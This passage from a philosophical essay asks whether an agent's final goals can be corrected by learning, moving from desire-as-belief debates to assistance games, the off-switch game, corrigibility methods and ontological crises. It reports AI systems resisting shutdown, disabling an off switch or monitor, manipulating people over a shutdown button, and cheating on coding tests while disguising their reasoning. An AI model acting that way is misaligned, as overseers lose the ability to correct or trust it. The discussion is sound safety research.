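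The two credences can't diverge if Ana is already certain that roses are good or certain that they aren't. But then no evidence could correct her opinion about them, just as no run of heads could correct Dana's opinion of her coin. *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (1995), by Arló-Costa, Collins and Levi, gives a related negative result with two exceptions, both named in its title.

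The contradiction is a problem for anyone who hoped that desires would correct themselves because beliefs do. Beliefs correct themselves by conditionalization, but conditionalization also stops desires from matching beliefs about the good. Ana's desire for roses could match her belief about their goodness today and no longer match it after one conversation with a neighbor.

### Strong belief and strong desire

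Bradley and Stefánsson reject Lewis's argument, but they have a simpler objection to the thesis. Suppose your friends Ann and Bob fall overboard. You are almost certain that it would be good to save Ann, and you find saving both about twice as desirable as saving her alone. By the thesis, your credence that saving both would be good should be almost 2, but a credence can't exceed 1. To stay within that limit, your credence that it would be good to save Ann could be no more than about a half. If six friends had fallen in, and you found saving all of them about six times as desirable as saving Ann alone, it could be no more than about a sixth.

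The thesis treats being very sure that something is good as if it were the same as thinking it very good. John Broome's version avoids this. In *Desire, belief and expectation* (1991), he proposes that a rational person desires a thing to the degree that they expect goodness from it:

V(A) = Σ *i* × C(the world is good to degree *i*, given A)

If saving one friend is certain to make the world good to degree 1, and saving both is certain to make it good to degree 2, their desirabilities are 1 and 2. Lewis's argument doesn't apply to this formula, because it contains no separate proposition "A is good" for Ana to be more or less sure of.

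Broome thinks his formula is one that Lewis and his opponents should all accept. They would still disagree about what makes a world good, since a Humean thinks that people's desires ultimately determine this. But a formula that everyone can accept can't show that anyone's final goals are open to correction. Bradley and Stefánsson show that Broome's formula follows from Jeffrey's once worlds have been sorted by how good they are. If the sorting just follows the agent's utilities, the tulip agent satisfies Broome's formula by counting a world as good to the degree that it contains tulips.

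The formula also leaves out a kind of motivation that Lewis's opponent wanted to include. Williams observes that it allows only judgements about complete outcomes to motivate, whereas it is natural to think that someone can be moved by the belief that giving this money to charity is good.

### Rejecting Invariance

Bradley and Stefánsson's main reply to Lewis is that Invariance is false, as Stefánsson had argued in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* (2014). In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of A is usually understood as its news value, or how much the agent would welcome learning that A is true. A tautology is no news, so its value stays fixed, normally at zero. The average of the values of A and not-A, weighted by the agent's credences, must equal that fixed value.

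Suppose a garden with roses is worth 100 more to Ana than one without. If her credence that roses will grow is 0.5, learning that they will is worth +50 and learning that they won't is worth −50. If her credence is 0.9, the figures are +10 and −90. Once she is certain that they will grow, being told so again is worth nothing. So learning A does change the desirability of A, and Lewis can't derive his contradiction.

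Lewis defended Invariance by arguing that a fully described possibility includes a hypothesis about what is good, so its value can't depend on the agent's own opinions about goodness. If pain were the only good and we were all about to suffer terribly for ever, he would have to call that good, however sure he was that pain is bad. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that a description complete enough for this argument would also have to settle whether the possibility it describes is itself good. Someone can believe that rain tomorrow would be good without accepting strange propositions that assess their own goodness.

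This reply seems right about news value, but it doesn't help much with correcting goals. When the news value of roses falls from 50 to 0, Ana hasn't discovered anything wrong with roses. Bradley and Stefánsson say that only the numbers change and that her ranking of possible worlds can stay the same. To keep desire equal to expected goodness, they also have to let a world's level of goodness change as the agent learns, even though nothing in that world is different. Measuring desirability from a fixed point, as Williams does in setting out Lewis's argument, restores both Invariance and the contradiction.

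### Separating facts from values

Bradley and List show that the thesis and Invariance can both hold if non-evaluative and evaluative facts are represented separately. They describe each possible world as a pair of states, one for each kind of fact. An agent's credence in a world is then the product of its credences in the two states.

Ana's credences had this form before she spoke to her neighbour. She gave a half to roses growing, a half to their being good, and a quarter to each combination. The neighbour's remark mixed fact with value, so her credences no longer had this form. If Ana learned only about soil, seeds and weather, her credence that roses are good would stay at a half, and the thesis would still hold without conflict.

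So the contradiction disappears, but observation can no longer correct what Ana wants. She could still revise her desires if she somehow learned a purely evaluative truth, but no fact about roses, or about what it is like to live with them, could count for or against their being good. Ana is in the same position as the tulip agent, except that she has a belief about goodness, which the evidence also can't change.

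Bradley and List don't insist that facts and values are always separate in this way, and they think Invariance loses its appeal where the two are correlated. They imagine people who are poor at the 100 metres but good at the high jump, and who would therefore like decathlon scoring to favour jumpers. If these people learned that they were going to sprint well, they might prefer the opposite. Someone who wants evidence about the world to correct desires has to allow such correlations and so, by Bradley and List's reasoning, must give up either the thesis or Invariance.

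### Changing the decision theory or the rules of learning

In *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, Byrne and Hájek (1997) prove a stronger version of Lewis's result and offer his opponent three possible replies. One is to replace Jeffrey's theory with causal decision theory, which weights outcomes by how likely they would be if A were made true, not by how likely they are given that A is true. These probabilities can differ. For example, if Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did, but if Oswald hadn't shot him, Kennedy would probably have lived. With causal weights, conditionalizing on A can change the desirability of A, so Lewis's proof no longer works as written.

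Williams rebuilds Lewis's argument using an agent that is certain how its acts would affect the world. Evidential and causal decision theory give outcomes the same weights for this agent, and the thesis that desires are beliefs about the good has to hold for it too, since the thesis is about all rational agents. Williams finds that one form of causal decision theory escapes the argument, if "A is good" means that something good would happen if A were true. But that form relies on credences about what *would* happen, and on some theories you can be certain that something wouldn't happen even when there is a small chance of it. Suppose the devil offers you one sweet, or two if you play a game in which a fair coin is flipped many times and you go to hell if it lands heads every time. On those theories you can be certain that the coin wouldn't land heads every time, so you should play for the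 extra sweet. Williams takes this as a reason to reject that form of decision theory.

Byrne and Hájek also suggest that Lewis refutes the thesis only for extremely idealized agents, and that decision theory may not be able to express what his opponent believes. Either could be true. But Good's theorem about free evidence is also about idealized agents, so someone who sets the idealization aside for desires would have to show separately that ordinary people's beliefs about goodness improve with evidence.

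Williams would prefer to question which kinds of learning are possible. Even if rational agents always learn by conditionalizing, they may not be able to learn just any proposition and nothing else. Perhaps nobody could learn exactly "A, or A is good" without changing some of their other views about goodness. That would rule out the example of Ana and her neighbour, but showing it requires a general account of what people can learn about value, which Williams doesn't attempt to give in his paper.

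### Letting goodness depend on the agent

Lewis assumes that "A is good" expresses the same proposition before and after the agent learns something. Hájek and Pettit drop this assumption and let the proposition depend on the agent's state of mind, just as the proposition expressed by "I am hungry" depends on who says it and when. When Ana's credences change, "roses are good" may express a different proposition, and her credence in the new proposition can match her desire even though her credence in the old one doesn't.

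Lewis anticipated this move and called it "too easy", since there is almost always some proposition with the right credence. Hájek and Pettit answer that several serious theories of ethics make goodness depend on the agent. On the simplest of these, to call roses good is to say that you approve of them. The familiar difficulty is that Ana and a neighbour who calls roses bad then don't contradict each other, because each is truly reporting an attitude. Similarly, if Ana switches from tulips to roses between last year and this year, she was right about her approval then and is right about it now, so the switch hasn't corrected a mistake.

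Hájek and Pettit suggest that if people assume their minds work alike, a difference in approval can still be a sign that someone formed an attitude from poor information or by a faulty process. That would make real correction possible. But attitudes would then be judged by how they were formed, and Ana's approving of roses wouldn't be enough to meet that standard.

They also apply the idea to right action. A consequentialist, who judges acts by the good they promote, might say that the right act is the one with the most expected goodness given the agent's credences. Goodness can then be the same for everyone, and only rightness changes as the agent learns. This view is more attractive, but it lets Ana correct only her choice of means, which nobody doubted she could correct.

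### Desire as a conditional credence

In the table, Ana's credence that A is good *given A* was 1/2 both before and after the neighbour's remark. Huw Price suggested in 1989 that desire should match this conditional credence. In *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, Campbell (2017) argues that Lewis's original thesis already required something similar, and that Lewis's argument is therefore unsound.

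Campbell keeps Invariance and introduces a proposition H, that a good state of affairs obtains. It is trivially true that H would be good and trivially false that not-H would be, so by the thesis V(H) = 1 and V(not-H) = 0. The desirability of a tautology is the credence-weighted average of these two values, which is C(H). Once the agent is certain of A, A is as desirable as a tautology, so V(A) = C(H given A). By the thesis, C(A is good) also equals C(H given A). If that's right, Lewis was wrong to treat "A is good" as a separate proposition that could gain credence while the conditional credence stayed the same, and the 2/3 in the table could never arise.

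However, Lewis had also argued, in earlier work on "if" sentences, that no proposition can have a credence that always equals a conditional credence. If he was right, no proposition could do what Campbell requires of "A is good". Campbell replies that this would be a new argument against the thesis, and that the earlier results are controversial.

Lewis never tried to refute the conditional formula on its own. He considered a view he called Desire by Necessity, on which V(A) = C(G given A), where G is the proposition that something objectively good happens. This is Broome's formula with only two levels of goodness. Lewis called the view "comparatively simple and unproblematic", but thought it differed from the one he was attacking because it implies that rational agents with the same priors and evidence would all want the same things. It may be more problematic than he thought, since Nissan-Rozen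 (2015) proves in *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis* that it can hold together with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases.

Even if it holds, whether it makes goals correctable depends on what G is. Campbell allows each agent its own version of H, and nothing in the mathematics prevents the tulip agent's version from being "there will be tulips". Its desire for fertilizer will rise and fall with the evidence about fertilizer, but its desire for tulips is C(tulips given tulips), which is 1 whatever the evidence.

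If G is a claim about objective goodness, an agent could begin with a credence of 0.6 that something good happens if there are tulips, and then observe something twice as likely if tulips bring nothing good as if they do. Its credence, and so its desire for tulips, would fall to about 0.43. By Good's theorem, it would even welcome such evidence if getting it required no sacrifice. Ana did the same calculation with the clouds, but she knew that dark clouds come before rain more often than before dry weather. Nobody in this debate has said what an agent would observe more often if tulips were worthless.

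## Goals that are uncertain or stated in terms that learning changes

The designers of an AI system can decide what it will treat as evidence that tulips are worthless. They might build a gardening robot that aims to grow whatever Ana wants and treats her complaints about tulips as evidence that she doesn't want them. What it tries to grow would then depend on evidence, and nobody would have to settle what is objectively good. Learning can also affect a goal by changing the concepts that define it. For example, an agent that wants to arrange atoms in a certain way might learn that atoms are not what it thought they were.

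### Uncertainty about which utility function is right

An ordinary agent is uncertain about what will happen, but has a single utility function for judging it. An agent can also have credences about which of several utility functions is the right one. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, models this as a probability distribution over values, which the agent updates as information comes in. The value of an act is then an average over the candidates:

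value of *a* = Σ P(*Uᵢ*) × (expected utility of *a* according to *Uᵢ*)

Uncertainty about utility affects an agent's behavior only if the agent could reduce it. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to Ana wanting only tulips and 0.4 to her wanting only roses, and that a bed of the right flower is worth 100 and a bed of the wrong one 0. Planting tulips then has an expected value of 60, and planting roses 40. If the robot could never learn more about Ana, it would behave like a robot with one fixed utility function that values tulips at 60 and roses at 40.

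To reduce its uncertainty, the robot needs a rule that links what it observes to what Ana might want. Suppose she lingers by the rose bushes on 80% of afternoons if she wants roses and on 20% if she wants tulips. When she lingers, the robot's credence in tulips falls from 0.6 to 0.12 / 0.44, or about 0.27, and it plants roses.

Researchers call the standard version of this an assistance game. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes it as a game in which a human and a robot share one utility function, but only the human knows it. The robot starts out uncertain about the function, and its ultimate source of information is the human's behavior.

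### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) use this idea in *The Off-Switch Game* to ask whether a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or defer, which means telling the human its plan and letting her allow it or press the off switch.

Suppose the robot is considering digging up an old flower bed. Its credence is 0.6 that this would be worth +10 to Ana and 0.4 that it would be worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it defers by leaving its off switch alone, and Ana knows the answer, she will let it dig only if digging is good. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, which is 4 more than acting at once.

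Ana's decision works like the free test in Good's theorem, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also make the comparison with the value of information. The robot gains from deferring only if her decision carries information. If she pressed the switch at random four times in ten, deferring would be worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the robot would do better to dig at once. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that agents will resist human override, but it accordingly limits this argument to agents that treat their goal as settled and human intervention as interference with no corrective value.

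The robot in the original game doesn't have to learn anything, because Ana makes the decision for it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) makes this criticism and re-proves the earlier results for a robot that uses machine learning to infer the human's utilities from her preferences.

### Fully updated deference

The gain from deferring shrinks as the robot becomes surer of the answer:

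| Credence that digging is good | Acting at once | Deferring | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A robot that is certain, and believes that Ana never makes mistakes, is indifferent between asking her and going ahead. If she makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, deferring is still better at a credence of 0.6, where it is worth 5.5. At 0.99 it is worth 9.4, less than the 9.8 the robot expects from digging at once. The two are equal at a credence of 0.95, so the robot stops deferring once it considers itself more reliable than Ana. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes the right result, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

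Yudkowsky objects that a capable AI won't stay uncertain, and he calls this the problem of fully updated deference. If the AI defers because people know something it doesn't, it can study them until it has learned all it ever will, and then it has no more reason to defer. It can also predict this in advance. Suppose the robot could disable its switch, spend a week studying Ana's letters and photographs, and find out with 99% reliability whether she would want the bed dug up. If the study took nothing away from its other work, this plan would be worth 5.9 to the robot, compared with 5.5 for asking her now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this gap. In their model the human's decision is the only source of information, and they say that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn from those sources and then decide.

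Designers can't solve this by making the robot permanently uncertain. If no observation could settle what Ana wants, the robot would average over the possibilities and act as if it had a fixed utility function. If designers made it less sure than its evidence warranted, it would defer more but be less useful to her. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) adds that an uncertain AI might still not defer, because it doesn't value learning or because it isn't certain it would learn what people actually prefer.

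If the robot has learned what Ana wants, it serves her by ignoring her mistakes, so the end of deference isn't obviously bad. The danger is that it becomes certain about the wrong thing. Scott Alexander imagines such a case in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay about this dispute between MIRI and Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley. An AI's designers think they have programmed it to satisfy human preferences, but it actually wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. It is uncertain about the colour and wants to find out, but nothing it learns about colours will make it doubt that it should make paperclips.

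### What the robot corrects and what it leaves alone

The gardening robot's view of what to plant meets all four conditions for self-correction. What Ana wants is the standard, her behaviour is the signal, and conditionalization is the process. The robot has its own reason to run this process because its final goal is to give her what she wants. But this makes the robot's *belief* about Ana self-correcting, while its final goal stays the same.

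We can see this by describing the same robot without any uncertainty about utility. Its single utility function assigns 100 to growing whichever flower Ana wants, tulips or roses, and 0 to growing the wrong one. With the same credences about Ana, it will make the same choices as before. When it switches from tulips to roses, its beliefs have changed but its utility function hasn't, just as when Ana checked the radar and decided to leave her umbrella at home.

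A goal as broad as "whatever Ana wants" may be all a designer needs, because a robot with that goal could correct nearly everything it does. But a mistake in the goal itself, or in the rule that links Ana's behaviour to her wishes, is much harder to correct.

Suppose the robot's rule is backwards, so that when Ana lingers by the roses, it concludes that she dislikes them. Ben also began with a backwards rule, about the test for the prize, but he could correct it because he saw where the prize was after each round. The robot never sees Ana's wishes and has to infer them from what she does. The hypothesis that she likes roses and chooses what she wants can predict exactly the same behaviour as the hypothesis that she dislikes roses and always chooses the opposite of what she wants, so no amount of watching her will favour one over the other. The robot could become excellent at predicting Ana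 and still fill her garden with flowers she hates. Its designers could make it uncertain about the rule too, but it would then need another rule for learning about the first one.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a mistake in the fixed part can defeat the off-switch result. (CIRL is another name for the assistance game.) In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe act worth 1 and a risky act worth either 2 or −50, depending on a fact about the human's preferences. The robot initially gives each possibility a 50% chance. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, in which case the robot scores the risky act at 54 when it is really worth −50.

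With this error, the risky act looks better than the safe one whatever the human prefers, so the robot chooses it and ignores an instruction to shut down. Learning about the human doesn't help, because the robot prefers the risky act most strongly when the human would most hate it. The disaster happens in 5% of cases and lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5, while the most anyone can gain is 2. Hard-coding the robot to obey shutdown instructions solves the problem, unless the robot can avoid the situations in which those instructions work.

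The designers might notice the fault and try to replace the rule. But the robot uses its current rule to judge what Ana wants, so it would expect the new rule to make it give her the wrong flowers. The argument for goal preservation then applies to the rule as it would to any fixed utility function. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, another of the resources for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, lists three ways an AI that learns its preferences from people could go wrong. It could remove the machinery that adjusts its preferences. It could manipulate people into expressing preferences that are easy to satisfy. Or it could predict what it will eventually learn and then ignore people who tell it they set up the learning process incorrectly.

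### Making an agent accept new goals

Designers might instead try to make an agent accept changes to its goal, whatever that goal is. The obvious method is to give it a utility function that rewards one goal until someone presses a button and another goal afterwards. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* explains that the agent then has a preference about whether the button is pressed. If the second goal is easier to satisfy, it will try to get someone to press the button, perhaps by frightening them. If the first is easier, it will try to stop them from pressing it.

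Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, offers a way round this. (A corrigible agent, in this paper, has no incentive to avoid changes that people make to its goal through designated channels.) The method starts with nearly any goal and builds a corrigible version of it in four steps:

1. Let the agent refuse any update to its goal at no cost, so that it has nothing to gain by going out of its way to prevent updates.
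2. Make the agent care only about the reward for its present choice, so that it has no stake in what its later self will pursue.
3. Set that reward to the long-run value the original goal would expect from the action if the agent refused updates, whether or not it does refuse them.
4. Add a small bonus for accepting updates.

Suppose an agent wants to reach a target worth 10, and on the way it must cross a tile that asks it to shut down nine times in ten. It can first make a detour to a button that disables the tile, which lowers the value of reaching the target to 9. With a bonus of 0.5, its options look like this:

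| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward under the corrigible goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there and refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight there and accept shutdown | 1 | 10.5 |
| Disable the tile first and refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the tile first and accept shutdown | 9 | 9.5 |

Under the original goal, the agent does best by refusing shutdown, or by disabling the tile if it can't refuse. Under the corrigible goal, it does best by going straight to the target and shutting down if asked. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, complains that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance. Hudson proves that this solution doesn't reduce performance until an update arrives, provided that the world responds only to the agent's actions and not to its goal.

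Hudson tested the method in two gridworlds, simple simulated environments made of square tiles. In the first, the agent had to cross two tiles that each had a 90% chance of requesting shutdown. It was supposed to accept shutdown from the designated tile but disable the other one. Across 64 training runs, agents with the corrigible goal accepted designated shutdowns in 89% of tests when both tiles were active and in 92% when only the designated tile was, about as often as the requests came. Agents in four other set-ups, including one that gave a large reward for shutting down, did so in fewer than 10% of tests. When Hudson removed the agents' ability to refuse, most disabled the designated tile instead.

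In the second gridworld, agents collected ripe and unripe fruit, but picking certain unripe fruit triggered an update that would make them collect only ripe fruit. Agents with the corrigible goal accepted the update 95% to 98% of the time, depending on how much fruit there was, while ordinary agents accepted it about 5% of the time. Agents given a large reward for accepting the update did so nearly as often as the corrigible agents where fruit was plentiful, but only 74% of the time where it was scarce.

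Hudson also gave three language models programming problems that they could pass only by cheating on the tests. A monitor read their reasoning and was supposed to shut them down before their code ran if it detected a plan to cheat. When the models had the goal of passing without getting caught and knew how to disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. With a prompt describing the corrigible goal, they disabled it 1% of the time but still cheated about 90% of the time. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to almost none.

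The language-model result is weaker evidence than these figures suggest. The prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor but not to disable it, and the result shows that they mostly followed this instruction. The gridworld agents learned their behaviour in training, but nobody has yet shown that training a language model on such a goal would have the same effect.

Even if it did, the agent wouldn't be correcting its own goal. The tulip agent, given a corrigible version of its goal, would let Ana replace tulips with roses without having found anything wrong with tulips. It would just as readily let a vandal with access to the right channel replace them with weeds. Hudson warns that people could use corrigibility to change an AI's goal from a socially beneficial one to one that serves private interests. Under this method, whoever controls the updates has to find the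 mistakes. One advantage over the off-switch game, according to Hudson, is that the method doesn't need an AI that already tries to maximize a human's utility.

### When a goal's concepts no longer fit the world

In the cases so far, learning has changed an agent's credences but not the terms in which it thinks. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that replaces its whole model of the world. Its utility function assigned numbers to states of the old model, and the new model may not contain those states. For example, an agent whose goal depended on the movement of atoms might adopt a quantum theory that has no clearly defined atoms. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states that a model includes.

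In his worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right and see when it is at either end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five positions. What should it want now?

De Blanc's method matches the two models as closely as possible, so that moving and looking around in one predicts the results of doing the same in the other. In the best match his program found, the ends of the new corridor correspond to the ends of the old one, the new second position to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. The new middle position corresponds roughly half to the old second and half to the old third. The agent then gives each new position the utility of whatever it matches, so it still wants to stand at the right-hand end.

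That seems right, but if the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four positions, the same match would give the new fourth position a utility of 1 and the new middle position about 0.5. Someone might say that the agent should still want the third position from the left. Measuring the corridor more carefully won't settle which translation is correct. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it works only for small models with a finite number of states.

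An ontological crisis gives an agent a reason to revise its goal that doesn't come from another goal. The tulip agent could value one garden at 100 tulips and the other at 10 because its utility function applied to both. If the function doesn't apply to anything in the agent's new model, the agent can't use the argument for goal preservation to decide what to do. This is also the nearest we have come to evidence against a final goal, because the agent has learned that its goal was defined in terms of a false model of the world.

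But the evidence shows only that the old goal needs restating. It doesn't show that standing at the right-hand end was a bad thing to want, or which restatement to use when several are possible. An agent could avoid the crisis if its goal were about its own sensory inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world outside the agent, and the agent might manipulate its inputs instead of changing that world.

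### Could an AI come to reject its original goal?

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig (2020) argues for the much stronger conclusion that an AI with a general understanding of the world may rationally change its final goal as that understanding develops. One part of his argument concerns what a goal means, and the other concerns whether it is valid.

Totschnig begins the first part with a question from Steve Petersen: if a superintelligence turned all the paper and all the people into paperclip-shaped objects, would those objects still be paperclips, given that nobody could ever use them to clip paper? An AI that decided they would not be paperclips would have reason to stop before it had used up all the paper and people. Petersen suggests that designers could avoid the question by specifying an alloy, a shape and a size. Totschnig replies that technical terms also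 depend on theories. The definition of a metre refers to light, a vacuum and a second, and if the physics behind these turned out to be confused, the AI would have to reinterpret its goal. If we were given an instruction about phlogiston or vital force today, we would likewise have to decide whether to follow it as the people who wrote it understood it, or as they would have understood it if they had known what we know.

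Totschnig is right that an AI's behaviour can change even if the wording of its goal stays the same. But this argument doesn't show that reinterpreting a goal improves it. One AI might decide that a paperclip has to be useful and another that it only has to be the right shape, even if both understand metallurgy and people equally well.

The second part of the argument would support a stronger conclusion if it were sound. Totschnig holds that a general intelligence would understand that a goal gets its force from some value or principle behind it and is "irrelevant and moot" without one. The AI would therefore adopt only goals that seemed valid by the values it recognized. He thinks this makes both the fear of a paperclip-making AI and the hope of keeping a superhuman AI under our control unfounded.

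The difficulty is showing that an agent would lose interest in a goal once it understood that the goal has no justification. The mind in the MIRI story, which makes titanium cubes and does very well on its ethics exam, could explain clearly why cubes are pointless and then go back to making them. Totschnig needs a reason why this mind is impossible, or at least irrational. He says that an AI would change its goal whichever of the four main views of where values come from is correct, but the views differ over what the new goal would be. If values come from an agent's own will, the AI might choose paperclips again.

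The computer scientist Louise Dennis agrees with Totschnig that an AI could change its goal, but she attributes this to the limitations of AI systems. An agent's model of the world is never perfect, so it might take an action that changes its goal without foreseeing this. Real systems also have limited time and memory, and may choose by rules of thumb or logical constraints instead of always maximizing expected utility. If they do, the argument that they would never choose to change their goals no longer holds. She finds it hard to imagine a superintelligence with a completely rigid idea of a paperclip, but doesn't think this shows that one couldn't exist.

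Dennis also doubts that a fully autonomous agent must be able to change its final goal. She describes a system that aims to serve humanity and makes paperclips until it judges that people have enough, then turns to something else. Most people would call this system autonomous, though its highest goal never changes. It drops paperclips for the same reason that the gardening robot drops tulips. Dennis argues that an AI might be both autonomous and friendly if people can build in the values that govern such choices, whereas Totschnig expects an autonomous AI to find its values for itself.

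## The Humean view that reason corrects ends only indirectly

Totschnig's argument depends on the claim that the mind in the MIRI story would be irrational to keep making titanium cubes it knows are pointless. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume gives the best-known argument that such a mind would be making no mistake.

Hume calls desires and emotions "passions". He thinks of a belief as a copy of something else, which is false when it doesn't match what it copies. A passion isn't a copy of anything. Being angry is a condition a person is in, like being thirsty, ill, or more than five feet tall, and such a condition can't be true or false. We use reason to find out what is true or false, so no passion can be contrary to reason.

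Hume says a passion can be called unreasonable in two loose senses. It may depend on a belief in something that doesn't exist, as when someone dreads a burglar who isn't there, or it may lead someone to choose means that won't work. Even then, he says, the judgement is at fault, not the passion. He might long for a fruit because he thinks it will taste delicious, but his longing stops when you convince him that it won't. He has changed his mind about the fruit, just as Ana changed hers about the umbrella, but he wants a delicious taste as much as before. On his view, if neither kind of false belief is involved, no preference is contrary to reason, not even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. An AI that knew all about baking and had no illusions about its giant cheesecakes would have neither kind of false belief, so its goal wouldn't be contrary to reason.

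But reason often seems to overrule desire, as when someone who is furious with a neighbour thinks it over and decides not to take revenge. Hume's explanation is that people mistake calm passions for reason. Passions such as benevolence, love of life and kindness to children can guide action while producing hardly any feeling. This explanation fits the case, but it would fit just as well if reasoning had produced the calm passion.

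Hume's own view is stricter than the modern Humean one. He says that people can knowingly prefer a lesser good to a greater one without being unreasonable, so he wouldn't fault someone for sacrificing a central end to a trivial one. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on instrumental rationality repeats an example of Broome's that makes this hard to accept. A man in a burning hotel intends to live and knows that he can escape only through the window, but he sits on the windowsill singing until the fire kills him. He has no false beliefs, so Hume can't fault him. Some philosophers, including Christine Korsgaard, conclude that Hume didn't believe in practical rationality. Most modern Humeans do, and think that an agent can be irrational for ignoring the means to its ends or for having ends that conflict.

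### Direction of fit

Hume's premise that a passion represents nothing seems too strong. Ana's desire for roses is about roses, whereas her height isn't about anything. Many of his successors say instead that desires have content, as beliefs do, but that a belief is supposed to fit the world, whereas the world is supposed to be changed to fit a desire.

The usual illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match what is in the basket, she should correct the list, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, he should change what is in the basket. A belief is like the detective's list, and a desire is like the shopper's. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, explain that on this view it is wrong to change a desire simply because the world has frustrated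 it.

This seems to be what the cheesecake argument requires. If an experiment fails, the failure counts against the AI's prediction that it would succeed, whereas the lack of a giant cheesecake only gives an AI that wants one a reason to make it.

Michael Smith turned the metaphor of direction of fit into a theory in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987). Suppose Ana sees that a door is open. If she believed it was shut, that belief will tend to disappear. If she wanted it shut, that desire will tend to survive and incline her to shut it. Smith argues that the same state can't do both, so no belief is also a desire. On the resulting view, as Law sums it up in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, a person needs a separate desire to be moved to act, whatever they believe.

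*Direction of Fit Accounts of Belief and Desire Revisited* (2010) argues that this theory is circular, because the perception that is supposed to drive out the belief looks and works like a belief itself. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, argue that the theory fails both as a description of how beliefs and desires behave and as a rule about how they should behave. As a description, it has exceptions. Dana's belief that her coin is fair survives any number of heads, and people sometimes stop wanting a job as soon as they hear that someone else has got it.

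The theory generally implies that wanting something makes it rational to bring that thing about. Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, objects that the theory cannot help anyone who hoped to explain rational action in terms of desire, because it defines desire in terms of rational action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) finds little sign of consensus on what the metaphor means.

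Even if the direction-of-fit metaphor is sound, it covers only mismatches between what an agent wants and how things are. The absence of roses doesn't count against wanting them, but something else might. Lauria and Deonna describe a tradition, going back at least to Aristotle, on which to desire something is to see it as good. If so, a desire for something worthless would be mistaken whether or not the agent got it. Direction of fit therefore gives us a reason to think that desires don't have to be true, but it doesn't show that they have no standard to meet.

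### Deliberating from existing motives

Humeans can allow a great deal of reasoning about ends. The most influential account comes from Bernard Williams, in *Internal and external reasons*. (He is not the Williams who wrote about Lewis's argument.) He calls everything that motivates an agent its "subjective motivational set". This includes loyalties, projects and patterns of emotional reaction as well as desires. On his account, an agent has a reason to do something only if deliberating soundly from that set could motivate the agent to do it. Someone who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to drink the petrol, though he thinks he does.

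Deliberating involves much more than finding means. A person might see that two ends conflict only if she pursues them at the same time, and decide to pursue one first. If they can't be combined at all, she can consider which matters more to her. She can also make a vague end specific. Someone who wants an entertaining evening has to decide what would make it entertaining, and going to the theatre would be more what the evening consists of than a means to it.

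Imagination can also change what a person wants. She may stop wanting something once she gets a more concrete sense of what it would be like, or she may picture something new and start to want it. Bernard Williams thinks there is no sharp boundary between reasoning of this sort and inspiration or conversion.

However far the deliberation goes, it has to start from something that already motivates the agent. In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family insist that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but he hates everything about military life. According to Bernard Williams, if Owen couldn't reach a motive to join by deliberating from the motives he has, he has no reason to join, and calling him irrational is "bluff". We can still call people cruel or selfish for what they don't care about.

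The cheesecake AI would have to decide whether a tower of cream cheese without a base counts as a cheesecake, and whether the 300 metres include the strawberries on top. The answers might change its plans considerably, but it would still be making cheesecakes. Imagination would probably change less. People often want things they have pictured only vaguely, whereas an AI that was good at forecasting would already have the details. Those details would put it off only if they engaged something else in its motivational set, such as a dislike of mess.

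### Exposing desires to the facts

Richard Brandt proposed a different test in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He asks which of a person's desires would survive if she brought all the relevant available facts to mind, vividly and repeatedly. He calls this process cognitive psychotherapy and intends it to be free of value judgements, so nobody tells her what she ought to want. He counts a desire as rational if it would survive the process and irrational otherwise.

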